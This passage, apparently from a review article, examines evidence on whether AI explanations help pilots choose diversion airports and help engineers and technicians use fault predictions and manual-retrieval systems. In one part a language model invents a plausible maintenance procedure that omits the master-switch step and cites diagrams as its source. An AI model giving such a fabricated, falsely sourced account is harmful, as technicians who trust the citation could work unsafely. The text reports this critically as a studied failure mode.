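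*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the trust ratings from the same experiment, though it reports 13 pilots and the other paper reports 12. Trust was highest with the reasons and lowest with the recommendation alone. Pilots also trusted the recommendation alone less if they had already used one of the fuller versions. Only about two pilots saw each order, so the evidence for this order effect is weak. It does fit a remark by one pilot in the 2014 study, who said he noticed that he missed the reasoning once it was gone.

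Lyons and colleagues conclude that automated aids should give the rationale for their recommendations because it fosters trust. This experiment doesn't support that conclusion by the standard of appropriate reliance. The planner's recommendation was always the best option by its own calculation, so pilots who checked less lost nothing. The experiment can show that explanations save effort when the advice is good, but not what happens when the planner has the wrong weather data and the skipped checks would have mattered.

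### What German pilots asked for

Starting in 2021, a group in Munich asked pilots what help they wanted. The four pilots in the first round of interviews, described earlier, wanted reasons when the system disagreed with them but worried more about clumsy automation. They also tended to imagine the AI as a colleague and judged it as one. One pilot, who had tried a research prototype that reacted to events but didn't think ahead, told Zhang and colleagues that he would throw "such a co-pilot" off the flight deck. Another pointed out that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to find out what to expect, and wondered how an AI system could show how good it is.

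The group then built two mock-ups of a diversion assistant for a flight on which a passenger has a heart attack. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, describe both:

- **Global Suggestions** appears when an emergency occurs. Pilots confirm or change the criteria, such as runway length or distance to a hospital. The system then ranks the airports and marks the best one. Colours show how well each airport meets each criterion.
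- **Local Hints** runs throughout the flight and never ranks airports by suitability. It shows a table of nearby airports and marks any value that needs attention. A click brings up a written reason, such as "There is high traffic expected at EDDF, this could prolong waiting times." (EDDF is Frankfurt.)

After three interviews, Storath and colleagues reported that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive Local Hints. But in their 2023 paper, which covered eight pilots, five preferred Global Suggestions, mainly for the ranking and the less cluttered screen, and two preferred Local Hints. Four of the eight saw no big difference in what the two systems did, and five would have liked a combination. None of the pilots had used either system, because the researchers demonstrated the mock-ups over video calls.

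The pilots' comments on transparency are more useful than their votes. Five pilots praised the transparency of Local Hints and only two praised that of Global Suggestions, although Global Suggestions showed more of how the system reached its result. The pilots wanted to know what was wrong with an airport, where the information came from and how old it was. None asked how the algorithm worked, so a sentence about Frankfurt's traffic helps them more than one about a model's weights. One pilot asked for a link from each suggestion to the raw report behind it.

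The interviews also revealed a problem with expecting explanations to produce appropriate reliance. Most of the pilots said they would double-check the system or decide for themselves first. But when asked what they would do if the system lacked an important fact, several objected to having to judge its reliability in an emergency. One said that if he had to use it like that, "I wouldn't use it at all," because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. Zhang and colleagues see the two attitudes as compatible because pilots accept that the system will miss things, but want it to fit into their own decision without giving them the extra task of judging its reliability.

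An airline pilot in the early interviews said that if something went wrong, he could show a court a screenshot of the certified system's advice and say that he had followed it. A clear written reason would be even stronger evidence. Storath and colleagues note that this could lead pilots to follow the advice when in doubt.

### The experiment with 32 pilots

The group's 2024 experiment is the strongest of these studies, because pilots made decisions in a simulator and some of the advice was poor. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, recruited 32 professional pilots, 30 of them first officers, from four German airlines. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours and 1.5 real diversions. Each flew alone in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with the assistant on a tablet beside it.

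The team divided the pilots evenly between four versions of the assistant:

| Version | During normal flight | During the emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Nothing | Table of nearby airports |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Ranked table with up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendation |
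| Combined | Table with possible problems highlighted | Ranked table with up to three recommended airports |

All three AI versions used red and yellow highlights to explain their recommendations. Red meant that an airport failed a criterion, and yellow meant that it barely met one. The software scored airports without machine learning, using a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Still, the formula weighed so many criteria that pilots couldn't easily tell what had decided the ranking.

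Each pilot faced three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. This was meant to be good advice, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there.

In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four other pilots had discussed this case in an earlier focus group and said they would stay in Europe and fly to Faro or back to Tenerife. The researchers expected the 32 pilots to resist the recommendation for the same reason, but 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. What pilots say in a discussion can differ from what they do with a patient on board, which is a reason for caution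 about all the interviews.

The third emergency tested for over-reliance. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate. Other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was already filling up, but the system didn't take traffic into account. The researchers told any pilot who asked or raised concerns about traffic that Hanover was running out of room.

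| Pilots out of eight | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as those without AI to choose Hanover without thinking about traffic (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of traffic had both set the system's suggestions aside and worked out their own options.

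Half of the pilots given continuous support chose Hanover, although the system made no recommendation. The system's colours help to explain this. It highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, which gave a true fact too much emphasis. Pilots in the baseline group dismissed the wet runway with a short comment or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe, and one said it was part of the reason he had looked at Hanover.

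Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support makes it possible to show recommendations with less over-reliance. The counts are consistent with this but don't establish it. The team compared each AI version only with the baseline. Using the same one-sided test, we get p = 0.30 for recommendations versus continuous support and p = 0.16 for recommendations versus the combined version. With eight pilots per group, either difference could easily be chance.

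The AI's effect on decision times depended on the situation. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than without AI, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots were 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone, a difference that was also marginally significant (p = 0.073), but they were no faster with recommendations alone than without AI. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and the times hardly differed.

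Thirty of the 32 pilots said they most valued the quick overview of information that they now have to collect from several places. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found no use for them. Everyone accepted the highlights in principle, though seven stressed that these had to make sense. One pilot who had used continuous support felt in control of the system rather than controlled by it.

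### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Zhang and colleagues draw a general argument from these results about forwards and backwards reasoning. A pilot who reasons forwards starts with the situation, works out which airports are possible, compares them and chooses one. A pilot who reasons backwards starts with the system's choice, looks for a reason to reject it, and accepts it if nothing on the screen looks wrong.

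An explanation attached to a finished recommendation can make the second kind of reasoning easier without making it safer. Suppose the explanation is "Hanover: fuel sufficient, runway dry, good ground connections to Hamburg." The pilot can check these facts and find them all true. But the explanation directs attention to the facts the system used, which don't include traffic. To consider traffic, the pilot has to stop reading about Hanover and ask what happens to all the other flights when Hamburg closes. The pilot could therefore make a bad decision even if the explanation is clear, faithful and correct.

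If this is right, the assistant should help earlier, while the pilot is gathering information. The group calls this process-oriented support. It first identifies the hardest part of the job, which for diversions is collecting the facts, and helps with that. Any recommendation comes towards the end, to confirm or challenge what the pilot already has in mind.

The difference was clearest in the medical emergency. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm a plan of their own, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone. Many in the combined group had already noted Casablanca as the place to go in an emergency, so they could see at a glance that the system recommended it too. Pilots who had no plan in mind when the recommendation appeared had to check it first, which used up the time it was meant to save.

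The combined version is also the best argument for keeping recommendations. It had the shortest decision times in the first two emergencies, and its users considered the traffic at Hanover as often as pilots with no AI. However, those times exclude preparation during normal flight, because the researchers started the clock when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode. This is partly intended, since a minute matters less in cruise than in an emergency. But these pilots knew they were in an experiment and that something would go wrong within minutes. A crew that diverts once in several years may not study the table so carefully on every flight.

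Preparation also helped less when the emergency wasn't the one pilots had prepared for. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had flown on and the pilots' earlier assessment of the situation was out of date. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had been planning for an urgent landing, so their plans were of little use for finding a convenient airport near the destination.

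A bigger gap in the argument is that the experiment can't show whether explanations reduced or increased over-reliance. Every pilot who saw a recommendation also saw the highlights, and no group saw recommendations alone or with written reasons. The experiment supports the claim that a recommendation can narrow a pilot's thinking, but the claim that explaining the recommendation doesn't help rests on the argument and on the experiments with lay people.

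Zhang and Reicherts extend the idea to language models with a study of investment decisions. The subject is far from aviation, but the study tests the two approaches more directly. One assistant recommended funds and gave a short reason for each. The other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had missed. People with the second assistant built slightly more diversified portfolios with fewer trades. They also worried less about whether to trust the AI, because its comments concerned their own reasoning. But preferences were evenly split, and people found the direct recommendations easier to act on and a better source of new ideas. A pilot with a failing engine can't type out a plan, but a crew that discusses its options aloud has already put most of its plan and reasons into words.

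### Assistants built on the crew's own method

Many airlines train pilots to make decisions with a method called FORDEC, or FOR-DEC, in which they reason forwards from the facts to a decision. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the dash marks a pause before the decision. All eight pilots in the 2023 interviews mentioned the method without being asked, and several pilots in the 2024 experiment said the assistant's table was much like the one some crews fill in by hand.

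The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which the German Aerospace Center has been developing since 2021, supports the first three steps. It monitors the flight, points out anything unusual, and in an emergency finds and rates alternate airports. In early interviews for the project, pilots feared that they might not understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much effort. Würfel and Flemisch responded with a design that shows small pieces of information from the system's calculations rather than a full account of the algorithm. Pilots use their own knowledge to work out why an airport is rated good or bad.

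This suits experts in a hurry, because a captain who sees a short runway beside a low rating doesn't need a sentence explaining the connection. But it works only if pilots interpret each piece as the designers intended. In the earlier simulator trial, some of the seven pilots mistook an arrow for a forecast, and the pilots disagreed about what red text meant. Together with the red runway at Berlin, this suggests that colours and symbols are a risky way to give reasons, even though they are quick to read. The evaluations so far have shown that pilots can mostly follow the display and where they misunderstand it, but they haven't shown that crews choose better airports with it.

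FOR-DEC AI, a finalist at EASA's AI Days in 2026, is also based on the crew's method. Its selection recognized the idea and wasn't based on a test with crews. The best support for the idea is indirect and comes from the 2024 experiment, where pilots fitted a diversion assistant into FORDEC without being told to. But the same experiment shows why a familiar structure isn't enough. The pilots who flew to Hanover were also using FORDEC, and the system had left a fact out of the first step.

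The same question is more pressing for assistants that use language models, because they can write a persuasive paragraph for any airport. The tests of such models in simulated light-aircraft emergencies, described earlier, used an imagined captain and measured whether the model followed the handbook. They don't show what a real captain would do after reading the model's reasons.

### What is left for written reasons

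A written explanation adds little when the recommendation matches the pilot's plan, though the case for one is stronger at other moments. Controllers mostly wanted no explanation when they agreed with the advice, and the pilots who had already settled on Casablanca needed only the airport's name.

Written explanations could help during the cruise, when pilots have time to read them. They can show how serious a problem is, which a red cell can't. "Berlin: runway slightly wet, landing distance sufficient" would probably have worried fewer pilots than the red highlight did. Local Hints attached sentences like this to individual facts about each airport, and pilots found it the more transparent of the two systems.

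An explanation could also help when the pilot and the system disagree. In the 2024 experiment, pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and some did so because their favourite airport wasn't on the list. Most got it onto the list by relaxing a criterion they considered unimportant. One failed, which made him reconsider his choice. A sentence explaining why his airport ranked lower could have prompted him to do so sooner.

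Text can also define the numbers the system shows. Only three of the 32 pilots wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know exactly what it had taken into account. They asked whether the time to the destination included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping distance allowed for a technical failure. A pilot who guesses wrong about the reserve could misjudge the fuel by half an hour of flying. A few words in the label would make this clear, and the wording would be the same on every flight, so crews could learn it in training.

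The most valuable sentence in an explanation may be one that says what the system hasn't checked. The researchers had told all the pilots beforehand that the AI used only the data in the table, yet six of the eight who received recommendations still flew to Hanover without considering the traffic. A general warning before the flight evidently wasn't enough. A specific warning beside the recommendation, such as "Traffic at Hanover not checked," would give the pilot a reason to make one radio call. No study has yet tested whether pilots would read it and make the call.

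## Do explanations help engineers and maintenance crews?

Engineers use explanations to decide whether to remove a part, while technicians use them to decide what to test next. Technicians can usually find out within hours whether the advice was right, but engineers may never find out, because a pump removed early can't go on to fail in service. Engineers therefore depend more on the reasons given for the advice.

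There is less evidence for engineers and maintenance crews than for pilots. Most of it is about how well models predict faults or find manual pages, and the two most relevant experiments with readers took place outside aviation.

### Explaining a failure prediction

A prediction of remaining life usually comes with a list of how much each reading raised or lowered it. For the fuel pump, low outlet pressure lowered the prediction by 40 flights. *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) uses LIME and SHAP to produce these lists. Models built from decision trees can give a rule instead, such as "If outlet pressure is 8% below normal and fuel temperature is above 50 °C, the pump is failing." The rule is easier to understand, but it doesn't show how much each reading affected the prediction.

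An anomaly model flags unusual data without predicting when anything will fail, so its explanation mostly shows the reader where to look. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives an example from circuit board inspection, in which the anomaly model colours the suspicious part of a photograph and a language model describes the result. According to the description, the yellow area around a connector "is where the model localized the suspected anomaly", and an inspector should check it for a missing, incorrect, misaligned or faulty component. That list covers nearly everything that can be wrong with a component, so the explanation does little to narrow down what is wrong.

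Research often stops once a model can produce such an explanation. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey, found more than ten measures of how well the algorithms perform, but much less attention to the quality of the explanations. Khan and colleagues test a method, and Henry and colleagues, whose 411 readable rules came up earlier, evaluate a model. *Predictive maintenance in aircraft engine maintenance using the C-MAPSS dataset* (Özcan, 2026) compares classifiers on NASA's public data from simulated engines. None of these three papers tests whether an engineer makes better decisions about removing parts. Simulated engines are useful for scoring predictions because researchers know exactly when each one failed, but no one had to decide whether to ground them or fly them for another week.

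### A test with hydraulic faults

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) used a task closer to an engineer's. In the study, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. A decision aid also classified each of the 48 cases, eight of them wrongly. The students always saw graphs of the sensor readings and a table of probabilities. Depending on the block of cases, they also saw the weights of the five readings behind the aid's classification, the if-then rules behind it, both, or neither.

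The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation. A figure above 1 means the odds of a correct response were higher with the explanation.

| Explanation | Judged the part correctly | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 1.52 (p = 0.06) | 1.61 (p = 0.07) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |
| Rules | 0.96 (p = 0.88) | 0.88 (p = 0.60) | 1.30 (p = 0.55) |
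| Both | 1.23 (p = 0.33) | 1.19 (p = 0.48) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |

(The paper prints 0.17 where the table has 1.19, but 0.17 is the logarithm of the odds ratio.)

None of these differences is statistically significant, and neither are the changes in trust, workload and response time. The paper reports p = 0.66 for the students' confidence in their answers, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so the explanations may have affected how confident the students felt.

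The study is too small to show that explanations make no difference. Each student saw only two wrong verdicts with each display. The results are compatible with the weights cutting the odds of rejecting wrong advice by 40%, more than tripling them, or having any effect in between.

The students also had little reason to use the explanations in this task. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues had trained them to read five sensor values, compare each with a threshold and average the probabilities, which they could do without knowing the aid's reasons. The explanations saved them no effort if they did the whole calculation anyway. This fits the earlier finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make advice easier to check. Still, the weights should have made some errors easy to spot, because in half of the wrong cases the aid had used a reading outside the approved five, and the list of weights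 would have included it.

Unlike these students, an airline engineer knows the fleet, has no fixed formula to follow, and may recognise at once that a pump flagged as failing has a sensor with a history of false readings. These differences could change the result. Knowing the fleet, for example, might make a list of contributions more useful, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

### Heatmaps for factory inspectors

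Explanations did help factory workers in one experiment. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes how workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 product assessments with help from an AI model. Some saw only the model's output, while others also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports that the heatmaps raised the share of defects that workers caught from 82.0% to 93.0%, with no loss of speed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for defective and sound products, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures imply that workers also rejected fewer sound products, about 0.4% instead of 4.8%.

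The heatmap probably worked because workers could easily check it by looking at the marked spot to see whether the solder was bad. The students with the hydraulic system had only more numbers to look at, and an engineer with a prediction about a pump is in much the same position.

The factory result should therefore apply best to visual inspection. Miller and colleagues mention a GE Aerospace tool that looks for damage in images of turbine blades and, according to the company, halves inspection time. A heatmap or a sentence naming the damaged blade could help an inspector in the same way. But the company's figure measures only speed, and inspectors could also save time by accepting every image the tool passes without checking it.

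### Using the manual as the explanation

One fault on an aircraft such as the A350 or 787 can set off warnings in several connected systems, and intermittent faults may disappear before anyone inspects them (AviTrader, 2026). A technician with five messages on the screen needs to know which one to investigate first and where to find the relevant test.

A cited manual passage can provide much of the explanation. The technician has to open the approved procedure anyway, so checking the source takes little extra time. A fault-isolation manual also links each task to the faults and maintenance messages it covers, which shows the technician why a test suits a particular message. But if the AI ranked possible causes using past repairs, the passage doesn't show why one cause ranked above another. The explanation then also needs evidence from those repairs, such as the number of earlier oil leaks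 in the fleet.

*Aerospace · AI Product Design*, a designer's account of a maintenance adviser, describes a way to keep these reasons separate. The screen groups suggestions by whether they come from the manual, the aircraft's repair history, or both, so a technician can see immediately which ones the manual prescribes. Only the two groups that draw on repair history have confidence scores. The lack of a score for manual-only suggestions could mislead technicians, though, because software can retrieve the wrong page of a correct manual.

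*Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (2026) combines retrieval with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. A technician can tell how far the system has narrowed the problem down by whether it lists one candidate or six, without interpreting a percentage. The developers evaluated the system on 4,430 past entries from the FAA's defect records, not with technicians at work.

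### The Cessna 172 system

In August 2026, Ha and colleagues published a retrieval system that answers questions using the 961-page maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The system stores each page as an image, so it can search diagrams and tables as well as text. It retrieves the five pages that best match a question, and the language model GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them.

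Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 400 test questions and answers from the manual. The table shows how often the system found the right pages.

| Kind of question | In first place | In the first five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagram | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| Caution or safety note | 77.5% | 94.5% |
| Specification | 77.5% | 100% |
| All | 69.0% | 93.4% |

These are good results for a search tool, but the system missed about one caution page in 18. The test questions were also probably easier than technicians' real questions, because a model wrote them just after reading the manual. One asks for the figure that shows "the 0.25-inch notch location at the door low point," and a technician who knew that much would already be close to the right page.

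Two licensed technicians and two researchers checked the questions and answers, but no technician used the system on a job. On a basic processor, the system took an average of 12 seconds to find the pages and 5 seconds to write an answer. Nobody timed a technician doing the same search in a PDF, so the two can't be compared directly. Ha and colleagues cite a study by Jo that reported a 98% cut in search time for a different system.

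The score for the written answers is harder to interpret. The answers to 100 questions had an average "semantic similarity" of 87% to the correct ones. This measure compares the words of two texts by how similarly a language model represents them, so it doesn't mean that 87% of the answers were right. Asked for the torque range of a tube fitting, the system correctly answered 450 to 500 inch-pounds and scored 86.6%, slightly below the average. The same sentence with a wrong number might have scored nearly as well.

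### How a cited passage can mislead

One of the Cessna system's errors shows the danger better than its average score. When asked how to remove a radio antenna, the system missed the page with the procedure and retrieved the next page, which had only a diagram. GPT-4.1 then made up a plausible procedure from the diagram and cited the figures as its source. The answer omitted the manual's first step, switching off the master switch, and began by disconnecting the cable, which the manual puts last, after removing the screws and pulling the antenna clear.

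The system can find the right procedure and still miss a warning in it. The instructions for installing one avionics unit begin on page 333, continue after two pages of figures, and include a caution on page 336. The system treats each page separately, so it found page 333 but missed the caution. A technician who checked the cited page would find the instructions there and have no obvious reason to suspect that something was missing. The software should retrieve the whole task, and the text should link to all of it.

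A passage can also be accurate but apply to a different aircraft. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use a manual entry about an autothrottle as a test item in *CAMB*. According to the entry, the "arm" light behaves differently on control panels from two manufacturers, and on one of them it stays dark during the lamp test. A technician who read only the description of the other panel could replace a working light. According to the same entry, some aircraft get the outside temperature automatically, while on others somebody has to enter it before the autothrottle will arm. An adviser therefore needs the aircraft's registration or serial number before it searches, and should show which configuration the passage applies to.

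Old revisions cause a similar problem. Ha and colleagues note that the software has to process the manual again whenever the manufacturer revises it. Until then, the system may cite passages that are no longer valid, and those citations will look as precise as valid ones. Their test used one revision of one manual, so it couldn't measure how often a system with several would choose the wrong one.

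*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) extends the system to a Lycoming engine and adds a list of tools for each task. The maintenance manual lists special tools but not ordinary spanners, so Ha and Islam matched the manual's tasks to bolt sizes in the parts catalogue and used standard tables to find the tool. The lists were right for six of eight test questions and incomplete for the other two. Again, no technicians took part.

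For one of the six, the removal of a cylinder, the tool list was correct but the system did not retrieve the whole procedure. This is risky because a complete tool list makes the instructions beside it look complete too. The text should also distinguish the manual's content from the software's inferences, since only the manual's content is approved data.

### What CAMB measures

CAMB tests whether language models know enough about airliner maintenance to help find a fault. It has seven tasks, based on manuals, textbooks, exams and real cases. These are the best scores among the models tested, all from July 2025 or earlier.

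| Task | Material | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translate technical text into Chinese | 1,336 items | 71% |
| Name the faulty system | 100 faults | 84% |
| Assign a text to its manual chapter | 613 passages | 95% |
| Match a fault to its manual entry | 5,984 pairs | 87% |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 6,974 questions | 69% |
| Answer open questions | 202 questions | 62% |
| Suggest the next causes in a real case | 50 cases | 58% |

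The last task is the closest to a technician's work. In one case, a crew reported that the weather radar showed clouds in a clear sky. Technicians replaced the control panel and the transceiver, then found burn marks near the antenna and replaced it too, but the radar still worked poorly. The model gets this history and some background knowledge, and suggests up to five further causes. With only 50 cases, a score of 58% could reflect a true rate from about 44% to 71%.

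Three-quarters of the pairs in the matching task don't match, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 75%. Eight of the 13 models that a technician might use to choose a manual entry scored lower than that.

CAMB also tests embedding models, which many retrieval systems use to find passages. The best one assigned only 33 of 100 faults to the right aircraft system, compared with 84 for the best language model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that embedding models mainly recognise similar meaning and lack factual knowledge of maintenance. A passage about a similar-sounding fault in another system can therefore rank above the one the technician needs.

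Newer language models would probably score much higher on CAMB, but those scores wouldn't show that they can explain their advice, because most of the prompts require only an answer, without reasons. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model cites the current revision, includes the warnings or makes its advice clear to a technician. Like KEO's grades for maintenance answers, CAMB scores can help a developer choose a model before any technician sees the text.

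### What maintenance staff say about trust

The survey by Miller and colleagues gives direct evidence about maintenance staff, but only about their attitudes. In it, 37% said they trust AI to assist with maintenance, 42% were neutral and about a fifth said they don't trust it. When asked about an AI agent deciding without them, 29% agreed they would trust it.

Miller and colleagues' summary makes opinion look more divided than the answers do. They report that 72% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but this includes the 52% who were only "somewhat" confident. Just 21% were very or extremely confident. They also report that 70% don't trust AI to decide alone, but this includes people who gave neutral answers. Only 36% disagreed with letting AI decide alone. Most of these people seem undecided about AI, which is reasonable if they haven't seen how well a particular tool performs.

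Miller and colleagues conclude that staff will need explainable systems and training in how those systems work before they can trust them. They base this on their own framework, AXTENI, which links explainability, standards, safety risk management and trust to ethical decisions. Their survey measured levels of trust, but respondents didn't see any explanations, and the survey didn't compare people who had training with people who hadn't. Each person answered only once, so the results can't support the paper's suggestion that successful use of AI is probably increasing trust.

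### Claims from companies and armed forces

*Automated Failure Diagnosis in Aviation Maintenance Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a feasibility study of explainable diagnosis for the main wheel of the Dutch air force's F-16s. Maintenance crews often fill in repair cards before they know what caused a failure, so the researchers combined maintenance and usage data to diagnose it automatically. Diagnosis accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. The researchers included explanations to make the diagnosis transparent, but the model's gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the explanations helped the crews.

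Boeing introduced Dataliner, a maintenance platform built with Microsoft's AI tools, on 20 October 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft*). Its stated purpose is to connect fragmented data to support smarter fleet maintenance (Aviation Week, *Boeing Launches AI-Powered Data Platform For Digital Services*). Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May, and documentation is among the first intended uses (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*). These announcements show where the companies are investing, but not whether technicians find faults faster or make fewer mistakes.

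The software company webAI's product Frontline searches a 34,000-page set of manuals on an iPad without an internet connection. AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026) reports the company's claim that search time for an engine change fell from 16 hours to 20 minutes. This 98% cut is about the same as the one Jo reported. It is plausible for a job that draws on many parts of a manual, and it would free a lot of skilled labour.

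But the figure covers only search time. It doesn't show whether the software found every page the engine change required, whether its answers included the cautions, or whether technicians understood them. It also leaves out any time spent correcting work based on a wrong page. Working offline is useful in a hangar with a poor connection, but the manuals on the iPad don't change until someone updates them. Each answer should therefore show the revision number and date of the manual it came from, so the technician can compare them with the current manual before starting work.
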